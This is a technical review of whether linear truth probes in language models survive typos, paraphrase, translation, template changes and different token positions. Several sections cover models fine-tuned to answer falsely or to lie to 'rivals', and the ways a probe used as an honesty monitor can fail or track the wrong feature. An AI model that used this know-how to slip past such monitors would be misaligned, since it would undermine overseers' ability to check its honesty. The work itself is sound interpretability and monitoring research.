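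*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* concludes that the models' knowledge itself depends on how closely a statement resembles their training text. The evidence fits a simpler explanation at least as well, that the model can no longer identify what the sentence is about. Inserting a punctuation mark every five characters splits most words. If the model can't identify "Par;is" as Paris, it can't retrieve the city's location, even if that information is stored intact.

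With Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own answers deteriorated slightly faster than the probes did, as one would expect if the model had trouble reading the sentence. This could also be called brittle knowledge, but it is not a fault of the truth direction. A tester can check whether the model has trouble reading the sentence by asking it to restore the original. If it writes "The city of Paris is in France" and its activations still don't separate true from false, the failure has another cause.

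To check whether missing knowledge explained the losses, the researchers repeated the MMLU analysis with only the questions that the model answers correctly in their original form. The AUROCs were higher but fell about as fast. The slope was −0.67 for both the neural probe and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59, respectively, on all questions. So the losses don't come from questions the model couldn't answer to begin with. But because the screening used the unaltered text, it doesn't show that the model could still understand the altered questions.

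Negation and translation didn't follow the general pattern. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, which supports the view that earlier failures on negated statements came from freezing the probe. Translation barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUROC by more than expected from the other alterations.

### Paraphrased questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, a single-author preprint, tested a frozen direction on ordinary paraphrases. The experiment first trained two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers. The training used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A linear probe then learned to distinguish the activations of the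 "honest" version from those of the "dishonest" one.

The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on every model, and the usual controls showed no problems. The AUROC was 0.495 to 0.500 with shuffled labels and 0.487 to 0.522 using answer length alone. Matching the answers for length lowered the probe's AUROC by at most 0.0032. The direction also worked on MMLU questions, with an AUROC above 0.99 for four models and 0.91 for the smallest.

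On paraphrased questions it nearly stopped working:

| Rewrite (106 questions each) | AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Word substitution | 0.53–0.59 |
| Changed syntax | 0.53–0.59 |
| Back-translation | 0.52–0.58 |

The study concludes from this that the direction depends on how the questions are phrased. That is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result. MMLU questions differ from TruthfulQA questions in phrasing, subject and format, so a direction tied to TruthfulQA's phrasing should have failed there first. The three levels of rewriting also gave almost the same AUROC. If phrasing were the cause, replacing a few words should lower AUROC less than rebuilding the sentence.

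The failure may have another cause. According to the study's limitations section, the original computing environment was no longer available for the paraphrase test, and the fine-tuned versions in that test may have had different LoRA settings from those in the main experiment. The paper doesn't report these versions' AUROC on the original questions. If the direction came from one pair of fine-tuned models and the activations from another, it could have failed even on the original questions.

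The study's best control used two more versions of each model, trained on random data that had nothing to do with honesty. A probe told these versions apart with an AUROC of 0.99 or more from the first layer on. Fine-tuning therefore changes activations in ways a probe can detect, and an "honesty" probe can score perfectly by identifying which version produced an activation. In four of the models, the honesty probe was perfect by layer 3, which is very early for a model to have computed whether an answer is correct.

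The study's evidence against this explanation is that the honesty and fingerprint directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.05. But the fingerprint came from a different pair of versions, and two separate pairs would probably leave unrelated fingerprints. We should therefore expect a cosine near zero even if the honesty direction is only a fingerprint.

Someone could test this by running the unparaphrased questions through the same versions. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the paraphrasing caused the drop, and one near 0.55 would mean that the versions had changed. Until someone does this, the study is weak evidence about paraphrases, and weaker still about ordinary truth directions, which come from one model reading true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, in which "larger than" becomes "smaller than", are better evidence that a frozen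 direction can fail on an exact paraphrase.

### How much the answers themselves depend on language

Before looking at any probe, it helps to know how much a model's own judgements change with the language.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Models answered most truthfully in English and least truthfully in Basque, which has the least training text, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. Across languages, models did better on questions about universal knowledge than on questions that depend on a place or time. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) also reports that models were more truthful in English and in languages similar to it.

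Ahmad and colleagues asked eight models in each of the eight languages whether a claim was true or false. Averaged over the models, the AUROC of the answers was 0.87 in English, 0.86 in German and 0.75 in Arabic. Most of the drop from English came from the small models. Llama-3B's AUROC fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, whereas Qwen-32B's average over the other seven languages was only 0.006 below its English score.

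It is better to screen facts with true/false questions than with open questions, in every language of the test, because producing an answer is harder than judging one. When Datta and colleagues asked four models for the capitals of countries and regions, the models got 77 percent right in English, about a sixth fewer in German and about two thirds fewer in Urdu. A model that can't name a capital in Urdu may still recognise the correct answer in Urdu, so screening with open questions could exclude facts that belong in the test.

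### Refitted probes in other languages

Ahmad and colleagues also trained a new linear probe in each language, keeping each claim on the same side of the train-test split in all eight languages. The probes read the activation just before the model answers. Averaged over the models, the probes' AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. Llama-3B's answers in Arabic were close to chance, but the probe still reached 0.871.

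The small loss outside English doesn't seem to come from the translations. On the same translated claims, Qwen-32B lost only 0.004, while Mistral-7B lost 0.070. Running several models on one set of translations is a useful check, because faulty translations should affect all of them.

In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested smaller models in more languages. They translated Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities into 15 languages with Google Translate and trained a linear probe for each language. The table shows the probes' accuracy for some of these languages.

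| Model | English | German | French | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

An accuracy of 0.33 is well below chance. The test set has about 300 statements, half of them true, so a probe with no information should score within 0.06 of 0.5. The random split probably explains the low score. The dataset has one true and one false statement about each city, and a random split often puts one in the training data and the other in the test data. A probe that detects the city, but not whether the country matches, then gives the test statement the label it learned for that city, which is always the wrong one. Splitting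 by fact, so that both statements about a city stay together, would most likely bring these scores back to about 0.5.

The results for French and Spanish conflict with those in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, where translation into the same two languages did more damage than typing errors of similar perplexity. Li and colleagues used models no larger than most in that study, and their probes performed almost as well after translation in the 2- and 7-billion-parameter models. So translation into a major European language doesn't necessarily make true and false statements harder to separate.

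The test sentences may explain the difference. "The city of Lyon is in France" is easy to translate, but the True-False collection contains clumsy sentences that a translation program could easily garble. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* also took the activations for the French and Spanish text from the layer that worked best for English. Checking the translations by hand and choosing the layer again for each language would show how much of the drop in performance remains.

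The unchanged perplexity also isn't good evidence that the translated text was as familiar to the models as the English, because perplexities in two languages are hard to compare. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and tokenisers tend to cut French and Spanish words into more pieces than English ones. The later pieces of a word are easy to predict from its beginning, which lowers the average.

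### Frozen probes in other languages

All of these probes were trained on labelled statements in the same language as the test. Researchers rarely train a truth direction in one language and apply it unchanged in another, although this tests more directly whether the direction depends on language.

Datta and colleagues ran a similar test, training a classifier on English and applying it to four other languages. Their classifier is a small neural network instead of a linear probe, and it predicts whether the model's own answer to a question is right, not whether a given statement is true. The first row below is calculated from the percentage losses they report for each model on questions about capitals, where the classifier's AUROC in English was about 0.80.

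| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| The language of the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The information was present in every language, since a classifier trained and tested in the same language did almost as well in Urdu as in German. A classifier trained only on English mostly failed to find it in the other languages. One classifier trained on all five languages did nearly as well as separate ones, but it was tested only on those five, so the result doesn't show whether the languages share a feature or the classifier learned several.

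The transfer may have looked worse than it had to because the classifier read the last layer, where a model is preparing to write in a particular language. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* notes that representations of different languages overlap little in the top and bottom layers. Li and colleagues found that probe directions in other languages were most similar to the English one in the middle layers. For probes separating positive from negative hotel reviews in Qwen-1.8B, the German and French directions had cosine similarities above 0.6 with the English direction in most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya mostly stayed below 0.3. A frozen English direction would probably do better in a middle layer than Datta and colleagues' results suggest, at least in the major languages.

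Bürger and colleagues translated their statements into German, which is one of the easiest cases in all these experiments. German shares an alphabet and most place names with English, and models are trained on a lot of German text. Translating the statements into Arabic, Hindi or Chinese would be a more demanding test of the truth direction.

### The same pattern, turned

A frozen direction can fail in another language even if the model arranges statements in the same way there. An example from Ahmad and colleagues, cut down to two numbers per activation, shows how:

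| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) |
| Arabic | (4, 7), (6, 7) | (4, 3), (6, 3) |

The English truth direction uses only the first number, which separates the true and false English claims perfectly. In Arabic, true and false claims both score 4 or 6, so the frozen English direction has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe refitted on the Arabic claims uses the second number and reaches an AUROC of 1. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), from the four Arabic points and rotating them by 90 degrees puts each one exactly on its English counterpart.

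Ahmad and colleagues tried this on real models. For each language, they took 750 claims in English and in translation. They computed the shift and rotation that bring the translated activations as close as possible to the English ones, then applied both at up to three layers while the model judged new claims. They used truth labels to choose the layers, but not to compute the shift and rotation. The average AUROC of the models' answers in languages other than English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, compared with 0.870 in English.

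The AUROC fell to 0.621 in a control that matched each translated claim with a random English one before computing the rotation, so the gain depends on matching each claim with its own translation. A shift and a rotation keep all distances between activations, so they can't add information about truth. Part of what the models lose outside English apparently remains in their activations, but in a position where their last layers don't use it well.

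Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with a truth probe instead of a model's last layers, but it would be easy to add to a language test. The tester fits a rotation from the translated activations to the English ones, using only the training facts, then applies the rotation to the translated test facts and scores them with the frozen English direction. If this restores the AUROC, the model arranges true and false statements the same way in both languages, but along different directions. A monitor would then need matched sentences, but no truth labels, for every language it has to cover.

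### A direction that reverses with the language

A turn of 180 degrees would be worse than one of 90, because the direction would then give high scores to true English statements and false French ones. It would encode "true XOR French", where XOR ("exclusive or") means that exactly one of the two properties holds.

| Statement | True | French | True XOR French |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
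| The city of Paris is in Poland. | no | no | no |
| La ville de Paris est en France. | yes | yes | no |
| La ville de Paris est en Pologne. | no | yes | yes |

"True" and "true XOR French" have the same values for English statements, so English data can't show which of the two a probe has learned. On French statements, the frozen direction's AUROC stays near 1 if the direction encodes "true" and drops to near 0 if it encodes "true XOR French".

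Models have a direction that reverses under negation, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, so a feature that reverses between English and French isn't far-fetched. But t_P is useful because it records whether the city and the country in a statement belong together, whereas a feature that reverses between languages has no obvious use.

The limited evidence also looks more like a signal that weakens or rotates than one that reverses. If a classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 in English, a full reversal would give about 0.20 in the other language. The lowest value implied by Datta and colleagues' figures on capitals is about 0.41, for Mistral-7B in Urdu, and most of the others are between 0.5 and 0.7. A direct test on translated statements would still be worth running.

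Training on English and French together removes the ambiguity for these two languages but doesn't rule out a reversal in Arabic, so the test should include a language left out of training.

Text that mixes languages can help to locate a failure. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes such a test for detecting made-up answers in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. It trains one probe on Hindi and another on English, and applies both to Hinglish at the same layer and token position. To test a truth direction, one could write each statement in English, in Hindi script, in Hindi with Latin letters, and in Hindi with English names. If the frozen English direction fails on Hindi script but works on the same Hindi sentence in Latin letters, the script caused the failure, not the grammar.

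## Changing the prompt template

Truth directions that researchers fit under two different prompt templates range from nearly identical to almost at right angles, depending on which part of the template changes. In principle, a direction should survive a new template more easily than a paraphrase or translation, because a new template changes only the text around the statement.

### What a template can change

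Putting "Is the following correct?" before the Paris sentence and "Answer:" after it may add the same amount to every score, which only moves the best threshold. It may also change what the model computes. A model given a bare sentence only has to predict the text that follows, but when the template asks for an answer, judging whether the sentence is correct helps with that prediction. The template also moves a last-token probe from the full stop at the end of the statement to the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to reply.

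These effects usually occur together, so a tester has to change one part of the template at a time to tell them apart. The markup that a chat model expects around each turn is also a template.

### Contrast-consistent search

The first paper on truth directions already had to deal with templates. The label-free search by Burns and colleagues is called contrast-consistent search (CCS) and has five steps:

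1. Write each yes/no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each such contrast pair is right.
2. Record the activation over the last token of both texts.
3. Subtract the mean activation of all "Yes" texts from every "Yes" text, and the mean of all "No" texts from every "No" text.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities p⁺ (for "Yes") and p⁻ (for "No") and minimises the average of the loss L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
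5. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0.25.

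Without the third step, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 1 for every text that ends in "Yes" and 0 for every text that ends in "No". Subtracting the two means removes the constant difference between the endings.

The loss also doesn't determine which side of the direction is "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on each test set and kept the higher accuracy. Their accuracies therefore can't fall below 50 percent, and a direction that reversed on a whole test set would still appear to work.

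"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" used between 8 and 13 templates for each dataset. CCS's accuracy varied less between templates than the accuracy of the models' own answers, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. Two features of the method weaken this as evidence of invariance. The mean activations were subtracted separately for each template, which removes any constant that a template adds, and the probe was fitted on all templates together, then tested on new questions in the same templates. Logistic regression trained with labels varied even less, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and was more accurate (83.7 percent compared with 71.2 for CCS).

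In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before the question, such as that telescopes work by using beams from the eye. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent in the model's encoder, which processes the text, but fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent in its decoder, which generates the answer. The drop in the decoder was almost as large as the drop for the model's own answers. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual.

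### Why the loss can't single out knowledge

CCS is now mainly of historical interest, partly because Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can reach zero CCS loss.

A probe could answer "yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of words. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for those questions, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for all others. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, extends this to imperfect probes. It states that for any probe and any property of the questions, there is another probe that has the same loss but predicts that property.

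The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to match them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which property CCS finds in practice.

### Irrelevant words and other people's opinions

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on positive and negative film reviews. A random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent. With some random starting values, CCS instead predicted the final word with 100 percent accuracy. Two simpler unsupervised methods also mostly predicted the word.

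The final word still affects the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair, even though both halves end in the same word and its effect should cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that this happens because models also represent combinations of features. Let ℓ be +1 in the half that calls the review positive and −1 in the other half, and let s be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose part of the activation is ℓ·s·v, for some vector v. The difference between the halves then contains 2s·v, which points in opposite directions for the two words. This term averages to zero over the whole dataset, so it remains after subtracting the overall mean of each half, but subtracting the means separately for the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts removes it.

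Laurito and colleagues do this without knowing which words were added. They average the two activations of each pair, sort these averages into clusters, and subtract the means within each cluster. Averaging largely cancels truth because one text in each pair is right and the other wrong. The table shows accuracies on the reviews for Mistral-7B. The second method uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

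| Method | Means over the whole dataset | Means within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | – |

The labelled probe does well because the added words are unrelated to the labels, so it gains nothing by reading them.

In a more realistic experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a character's opinion, randomly choosing "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not represent anybody's opinion. Each text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could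 succeed by detecting whether the last word matches the one in Alice's sentence.

They also tried a character whose opinion was only implied. In the prompt's examples, Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes classified new texts about companies as she would. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on three other models, so the evidence for explicit cues is stronger than for implied ones.

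### Instructions that may not be irrelevant

Farquhar and colleagues also compared three templates that a researcher might plausibly choose for TruthfulQA, since adding "Banana" to a prompt is unrealistic. The default template asks whether a given answer to a question is true or false. The "literal" template adds an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" template presents the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly on the default template and better on the other two. In two smaller models, the differences were less systematic.

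Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to irrelevant details, because a method that detected knowledge shouldn't need an instruction to read questions literally. That conclusion is too strong for a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, since a warning about myths may lead the model to assess the answers differently, and then the activations should change. Burns and colleagues had already listed as a limitation that their method works only if the model actively evaluates whether a text is true.

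With an unsupervised method, a tester can't easily tell whether the model evaluates the statement differently or the probe has switched to another prominent feature. Labels make this easier because the tester can fit a truth direction under each template and compare the directions.

### A bare statement and a question

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* makes this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on nine tasks. Three require recalling facts about cities, three require counting how many cities in a list are in a given country, and three consist of equations with one, two or three operations. The probes always read the last token. One template is the bare statement, and the other four end in "Answer:" and begin with an instruction:

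- "Is the following correct?"
- "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?"
- "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?"
- the same question about the correctness of an arithmetic expression

In early and middle layers, the direction from bare statements had a low cosine with the direction from "Is the following correct?" on all tasks. For factual recall, the two became almost orthogonal. For counting and arithmetic, they were more similar in the last layers. But the four instructed templates gave closely matching directions despite their different wording. This agreement rules out the possibility that the cosines were low because the probes had too little data to yield a stable direction.

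Applying the bare-statement direction unchanged to the first instructed template gave a less dramatic result. For single facts about cities and their negations, AUROC dropped sharply only at particular layers. For equations, it fell but did not collapse. The largest fall was at layer 12 for one-operation equations, where the probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even on bare statements. On the counting tasks, the drop was consistently large.

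Two directions can be nearly orthogonal while the frozen one still works at many layers. Suppose a true statement adds +1 to each of two coordinates and a false one adds −1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each separates true from false. The covariance-weighted cosine would show how much the difference between the directions matters in practice.

Instructions also affected how well a direction carried over from arithmetic to facts. The paper fitted and tested each of these probes under the same template, so the results show transfer to new content, not to a new template. At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on equations with one operation had a mean AUROC on the three factual recall tasks of 0.96 with bare statements and 1.0 with instructions. A probe trained on equations with two operations carried over weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with instructions.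 The instruction about arithmetic expressions helped less than the more general ones.

The benefit of instructions varied. In the two Gemma models, they mainly improved transfer to factual recall from counting, not from arithmetic. Instructions could also make truth harder for a probe to detect within a single task. A probe trained on equations with three operations scored only 0.59 on that same task when the instruction was "Is the following correct?"

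### The colon, the full stop and the word "Answer"

The bare statement ends in a full stop and the instructed templates end in a colon, so the difference in direction could come from the punctuation. The paper tests this and several other explanations with variants of the template, in which dots stand for the statement.

| Template | Cosine with the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|
| Is the following correct? … Answer: | Low, close to zero for factual recall |
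| Is the following correct? … Answer. | Almost the same as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? … | High |
| Read the following sentence. … Answer: | Low in most layers, but higher than with an instruction to judge |
| Green table running bright. … Answer: | Low in most layers, but higher than with an instruction to judge |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" brought the direction back close to that of the bare statement, even though the question remained. The paper infers that the question alone isn't enough to change the direction.

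The full stop that ends the statement has the same activation whether or not "Answer:" follows, so results from the variant without "Answer" also apply to the end of the statement in the full template. At that token, the truth direction is nearly the same with and without the question. It changes at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to reply. The paper concludes that truth directions are not universal across prompt templates, but its main comparison changes both the template and the token position. The control with a full stop after "Answer" does not separate the two, because that full stop does not end the statement.

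### A separate truth feature or another computation

The model might have a separate truth feature for each kind of template. The high cosine similarity at the end of the statement is evidence against this, because a question placed before the statement could have changed the direction there.

It seems more likely that the model performs an additional computation when it has to reply. The last two rows of the table help separate the effect of the reply position from that of the request to judge. With a meaningless sentence or an instruction to read, followed by "Answer:", the direction already differs from the bare-statement direction, but transfer between tasks remains about as good as for bare statements. Transfer improves only when the instruction asks for a judgement, plausibly because the model then represents its verdict in the same format for facts and equations.

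A probe at "Answer:" may therefore detect the coming reply instead of the statement's truth. The reply's wording can't explain everything, since the directions agree whether the template prompts for "True" or "Yes". But in these templates a true statement generally calls for an affirmative reply, so truth and affirmation occur together. The question whether the model is "able to evaluate" a statement is an exception, because the literal answer is "yes" even when the statement is false. The paper didn't analyse the models' replies, so it's unclear whether they answered this question literally.

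The question "Is the following wrong?" would show whether a direction fitted on "Is the following correct?" follows truth or the expected reply, because a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" then calls for "No". If a tester freezes the direction and applies it to this new template, an AUROC near 1 means that it follows truth, and one near 0 that it follows the reply.

Jayabahu used a more thorough version of this idea in the game with the secret bit. Each prompt assigns a letter to each value of the bit, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and both the letters and the assignment change from trial to trial. In one Mistral-7B model, a probe at the last layer predicted the bit with an AUROC of 1.000, and another probe predicted which letter the task called for with an AUROC of 0.975. The same activation can therefore encode both the fact and the upcoming reply, and the training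 labels determine which one a probe learns.

In the same experiments, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. The true bit and the required answer therefore coincide in conversations with allies. Probes fitted only on those conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes fitted on both kinds reached 1.000. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so its variety may not account for the whole gain. In addition, the prompt stated the bit, which makes it easier to recover than a fact the model has to remember.

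### Changing the answer labels

Templates can also differ in their answer labels. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, had two models classify 9,123 statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection using three pairs of labels. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the model's answer from its activation on the statement without the question.

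The table gives two measures at a middle layer. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the probe predicts the label to which the model gives the highest probability. The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's own, and is 0 when they are identical.

| Labels | F1, Llama-3.1-8B | KL, Llama-3.1-8B | F1, Gemma-2-2B | KL, Gemma-2-2B |
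|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/False | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Valid/Invalid | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Yes/No | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

A probe trained on mismatched activations and answers had an F1 of about 0.5. The labels hardly affected the results for Llama at any layer, but they affected the results for Gemma more, especially in earlier layers.

Valer and colleagues fitted a new probe for each pair of labels, so their result doesn't show that one truth direction survives a change of labels. The activations were the same every time, because they came from the statement without the question. Only the answers that the probe had to predict changed. The experiment therefore shows that all three sets of answers are about equally easy to predict from those activations. Using the True/False probe to predict the Yes/No answers would test whether one direction predicts both, and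 would require no new activations.

The experiment helps explain the difference between the bare statement and the question. The activation over a bare statement already contains most of the information needed to predict the model's later verdict, including some of its mistakes. Llama's answers matched the truth with an F1 of only 0.86, but the probe matched Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.94. For simple statements like these, this information seems to be available before the model is asked for a verdict, even if it lies along another direction once the model is about to reply.

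### Leaving out a template

As with other changes of form, the test needs a template that played no part in fitting the direction. This held-out template must also differ in kind from the others. Because the instructed templates gave such similar directions, a probe fitted on three of them will probably pass on the fourth, which reveals little about any other kind of prompt. It is better to group templates into families and leave out a whole family:

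- a neutral lead-in, such as "Consider the following sentence"
- a question whether the statement is correct
- a question whether it is wrong
- a question with arbitrary labels, such as K for true and L for false, with the assignment changing between statements

All families should end the same way, for instance with "Answer:", so that the probe reads the same token in each. If the probe reads the direction at the statement's full stop, the tester can add the bare statement as a fifth family but must put any instruction before the statement.

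The tester fits one direction and one threshold on the training facts in all families but one, then applies both unchanged to the test facts in the remaining family. A refitted direction for that family shows what was achievable. The threshold shift is

shift = (m − c) / g

where c is the frozen threshold, m is the midpoint between the average scores of true and false statements in the held-out family, and g is the gap between those averages. If true statements score 5 on average, false ones score 1 and the threshold is 0, the shift is (3 − 0)/4 = 0.75. At any shift above 0.5, the average false statement lands on the "true" side.

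| Frozen AUROC on the held-out family | Threshold shift | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the refitted AUROC | Near 0 | Use the direction and its threshold |
| Close to the refitted AUROC | Large | Use the direction, but set a threshold for each template |
| Clearly below the refitted AUROC | Any | Treat the direction as dependent on the template |
| Well below 0.5 | Any | Check whether the direction follows the reply instead of truth |

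The confidence interval from resampling the facts determines whether two AUROCs count as close. The second decision is of little use for a monitor that will run on unfamiliar templates.

The tester repeats this until each family has been left out once and reports every result, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of prompt. For example, AUROCs of 1.0 on four families and 0.1 on the fifth average 0.82.

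## Changing the statement's length and the token that is read

A prompt template can change which token a probe reads without changing the statement, and this alone may change the probe's output. To study this effect directly, a tester can keep the statement's wording fixed and either read it at several tokens or add neutral text around it. Both seem to be mild tests for a truth direction, since neither affects the statement's truth value, though a tester can reasonably expect the same output at different tokens only once the claim is complete.

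### Where a statement becomes true or false

"The city of Paris is in" is neither true nor false, because it could continue with "France" or "Poland". A truth direction therefore has nothing to detect at "in", and its score there needn't match its score at the end of the statement. If the true and false versions of a statement differ only after "in", their activations are identical up to that point, and any direction has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there.

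It can be hard to tell where a claim ends. "The city of Bissau is in Guinea" is false, but adding "-Bissau" makes it true. A full stop rules out such continuations, so a tester can expect the same classification from the full stop onwards, provided the later text adds no evidence. A later token may carry less information about the claim, because that information may no longer help predict the next word. If the score drifts towards the middle, the information has faded, but if true statements start to score as false, the direction is tracking something other than truth.

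Most experiments read the final token, which can draw on all the earlier ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* states that the attention mechanism ensures that this token has gathered information from the whole input. The architecture only makes this possible, and whether a trained model does it for a given kind of sentence has to be tested. The final token has another advantage in that paper's datasets. Every statement ends in a full stop, so the probe reads the same token in true and false statements, whereas a probe that reads the country name would also pick up the difference between "France" and "Poland".

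### Scores before the claim is complete

Most truth probes are trained only on final tokens, but a tester can apply them to any token. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* applied a difference-of-means probe this way at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B. A calibration step withheld the label when a score fell outside the usual range for true and false statements, so words such as "the", "city" and "of" should have received no label. The probe still gave confident labels to tokens before the claim in five example statements, and to some tokens in a text that makes no factual claim.

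In one of these examples, the text continued after the claim. At the full stop, the probe correctly labelled the statement false, with a value of 0.39 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). At the question mark that ended the text, the value was 0.95, so the probe labelled the statement true.

The flip at the question mark is more worrying than the early labels, because the claim was already complete and a monitor that reads only the last token would have given the wrong label. The early labels are less worrying because a linear probe returns a number for any vector, and calibrating it on final tokens doesn't guarantee that the number is meaningful at a token like "city". Both results come from one statement in one model.

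A score taken before the claim might also reflect what the model is about to write. The same paper shifted the activation over the last token of an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", along several truth directions. This affected the probability of the correct ending differently from that of random text of the same length. The effect was 0.16 standard deviations for the difference-of-means direction and 0.44 for the paper's own. These directions therefore influence the model's output before the statement makes a claim.

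### Letting the probe find the tokens

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* concludes that a probe should find the informative tokens itself. Its method, called sAwMIL, treats each statement as a bag of activations, only a few of which need to carry the signal. Training a detector for true statements takes three steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that pushes every activation from the other statements to the negative side. For a true statement, constrain only the average over its tokens. If one of n tokens counts as +1 and the rest as −1, this average is (2 − n)/n, or −0.75 for 8 tokens.
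2. Use this classifier to score all tokens in the true statements. Label the highest-scoring ones positive if they come from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all others negative.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the individual tokens with these new labels.

The method trains two more detectors in the same way, one for false statements and one for statements about invented entities, and combines the three into probabilities. In the example statements, the detectors labelled only tokens that completed a claim. This is partly a result of how they were trained, because step 2 never allows an earlier token to be positive. The detectors aren't given the point where the claim is completed at test time, so they did learn to recognise it, but they may do this just by recognising a country name or a full stop.

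The paper tested 16 models on three datasets, and sAwMIL outperformed a similar classifier trained on last tokens in 46 of the 48 combinations. In this comparison, the last-token classifier scored every token and the highest score decided the label. This put it at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on earlier tokens. When applied only to the last token, it performed comparably to sAwMIL on the topic it was trained on, although sAwMIL generalized better to other topics. The 46 wins are therefore a reason not to apply a last-token classifier to every token, but much weaker evidence against using the last token.

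Training on all tokens also changes what a direction represents. The detector for true statements must separate completed true claims from both false claims and unfinished text, so its direction probably includes a component for "a claim has just been completed". The detector for false statements needs the same component. The paper finds that the two directions are not opposites and infers that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. However, the shared component could explain at least part of why the directions aren't opposites, even if the model encoded truth and falsehood as exact opposites.

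### The tokens that contain the answer

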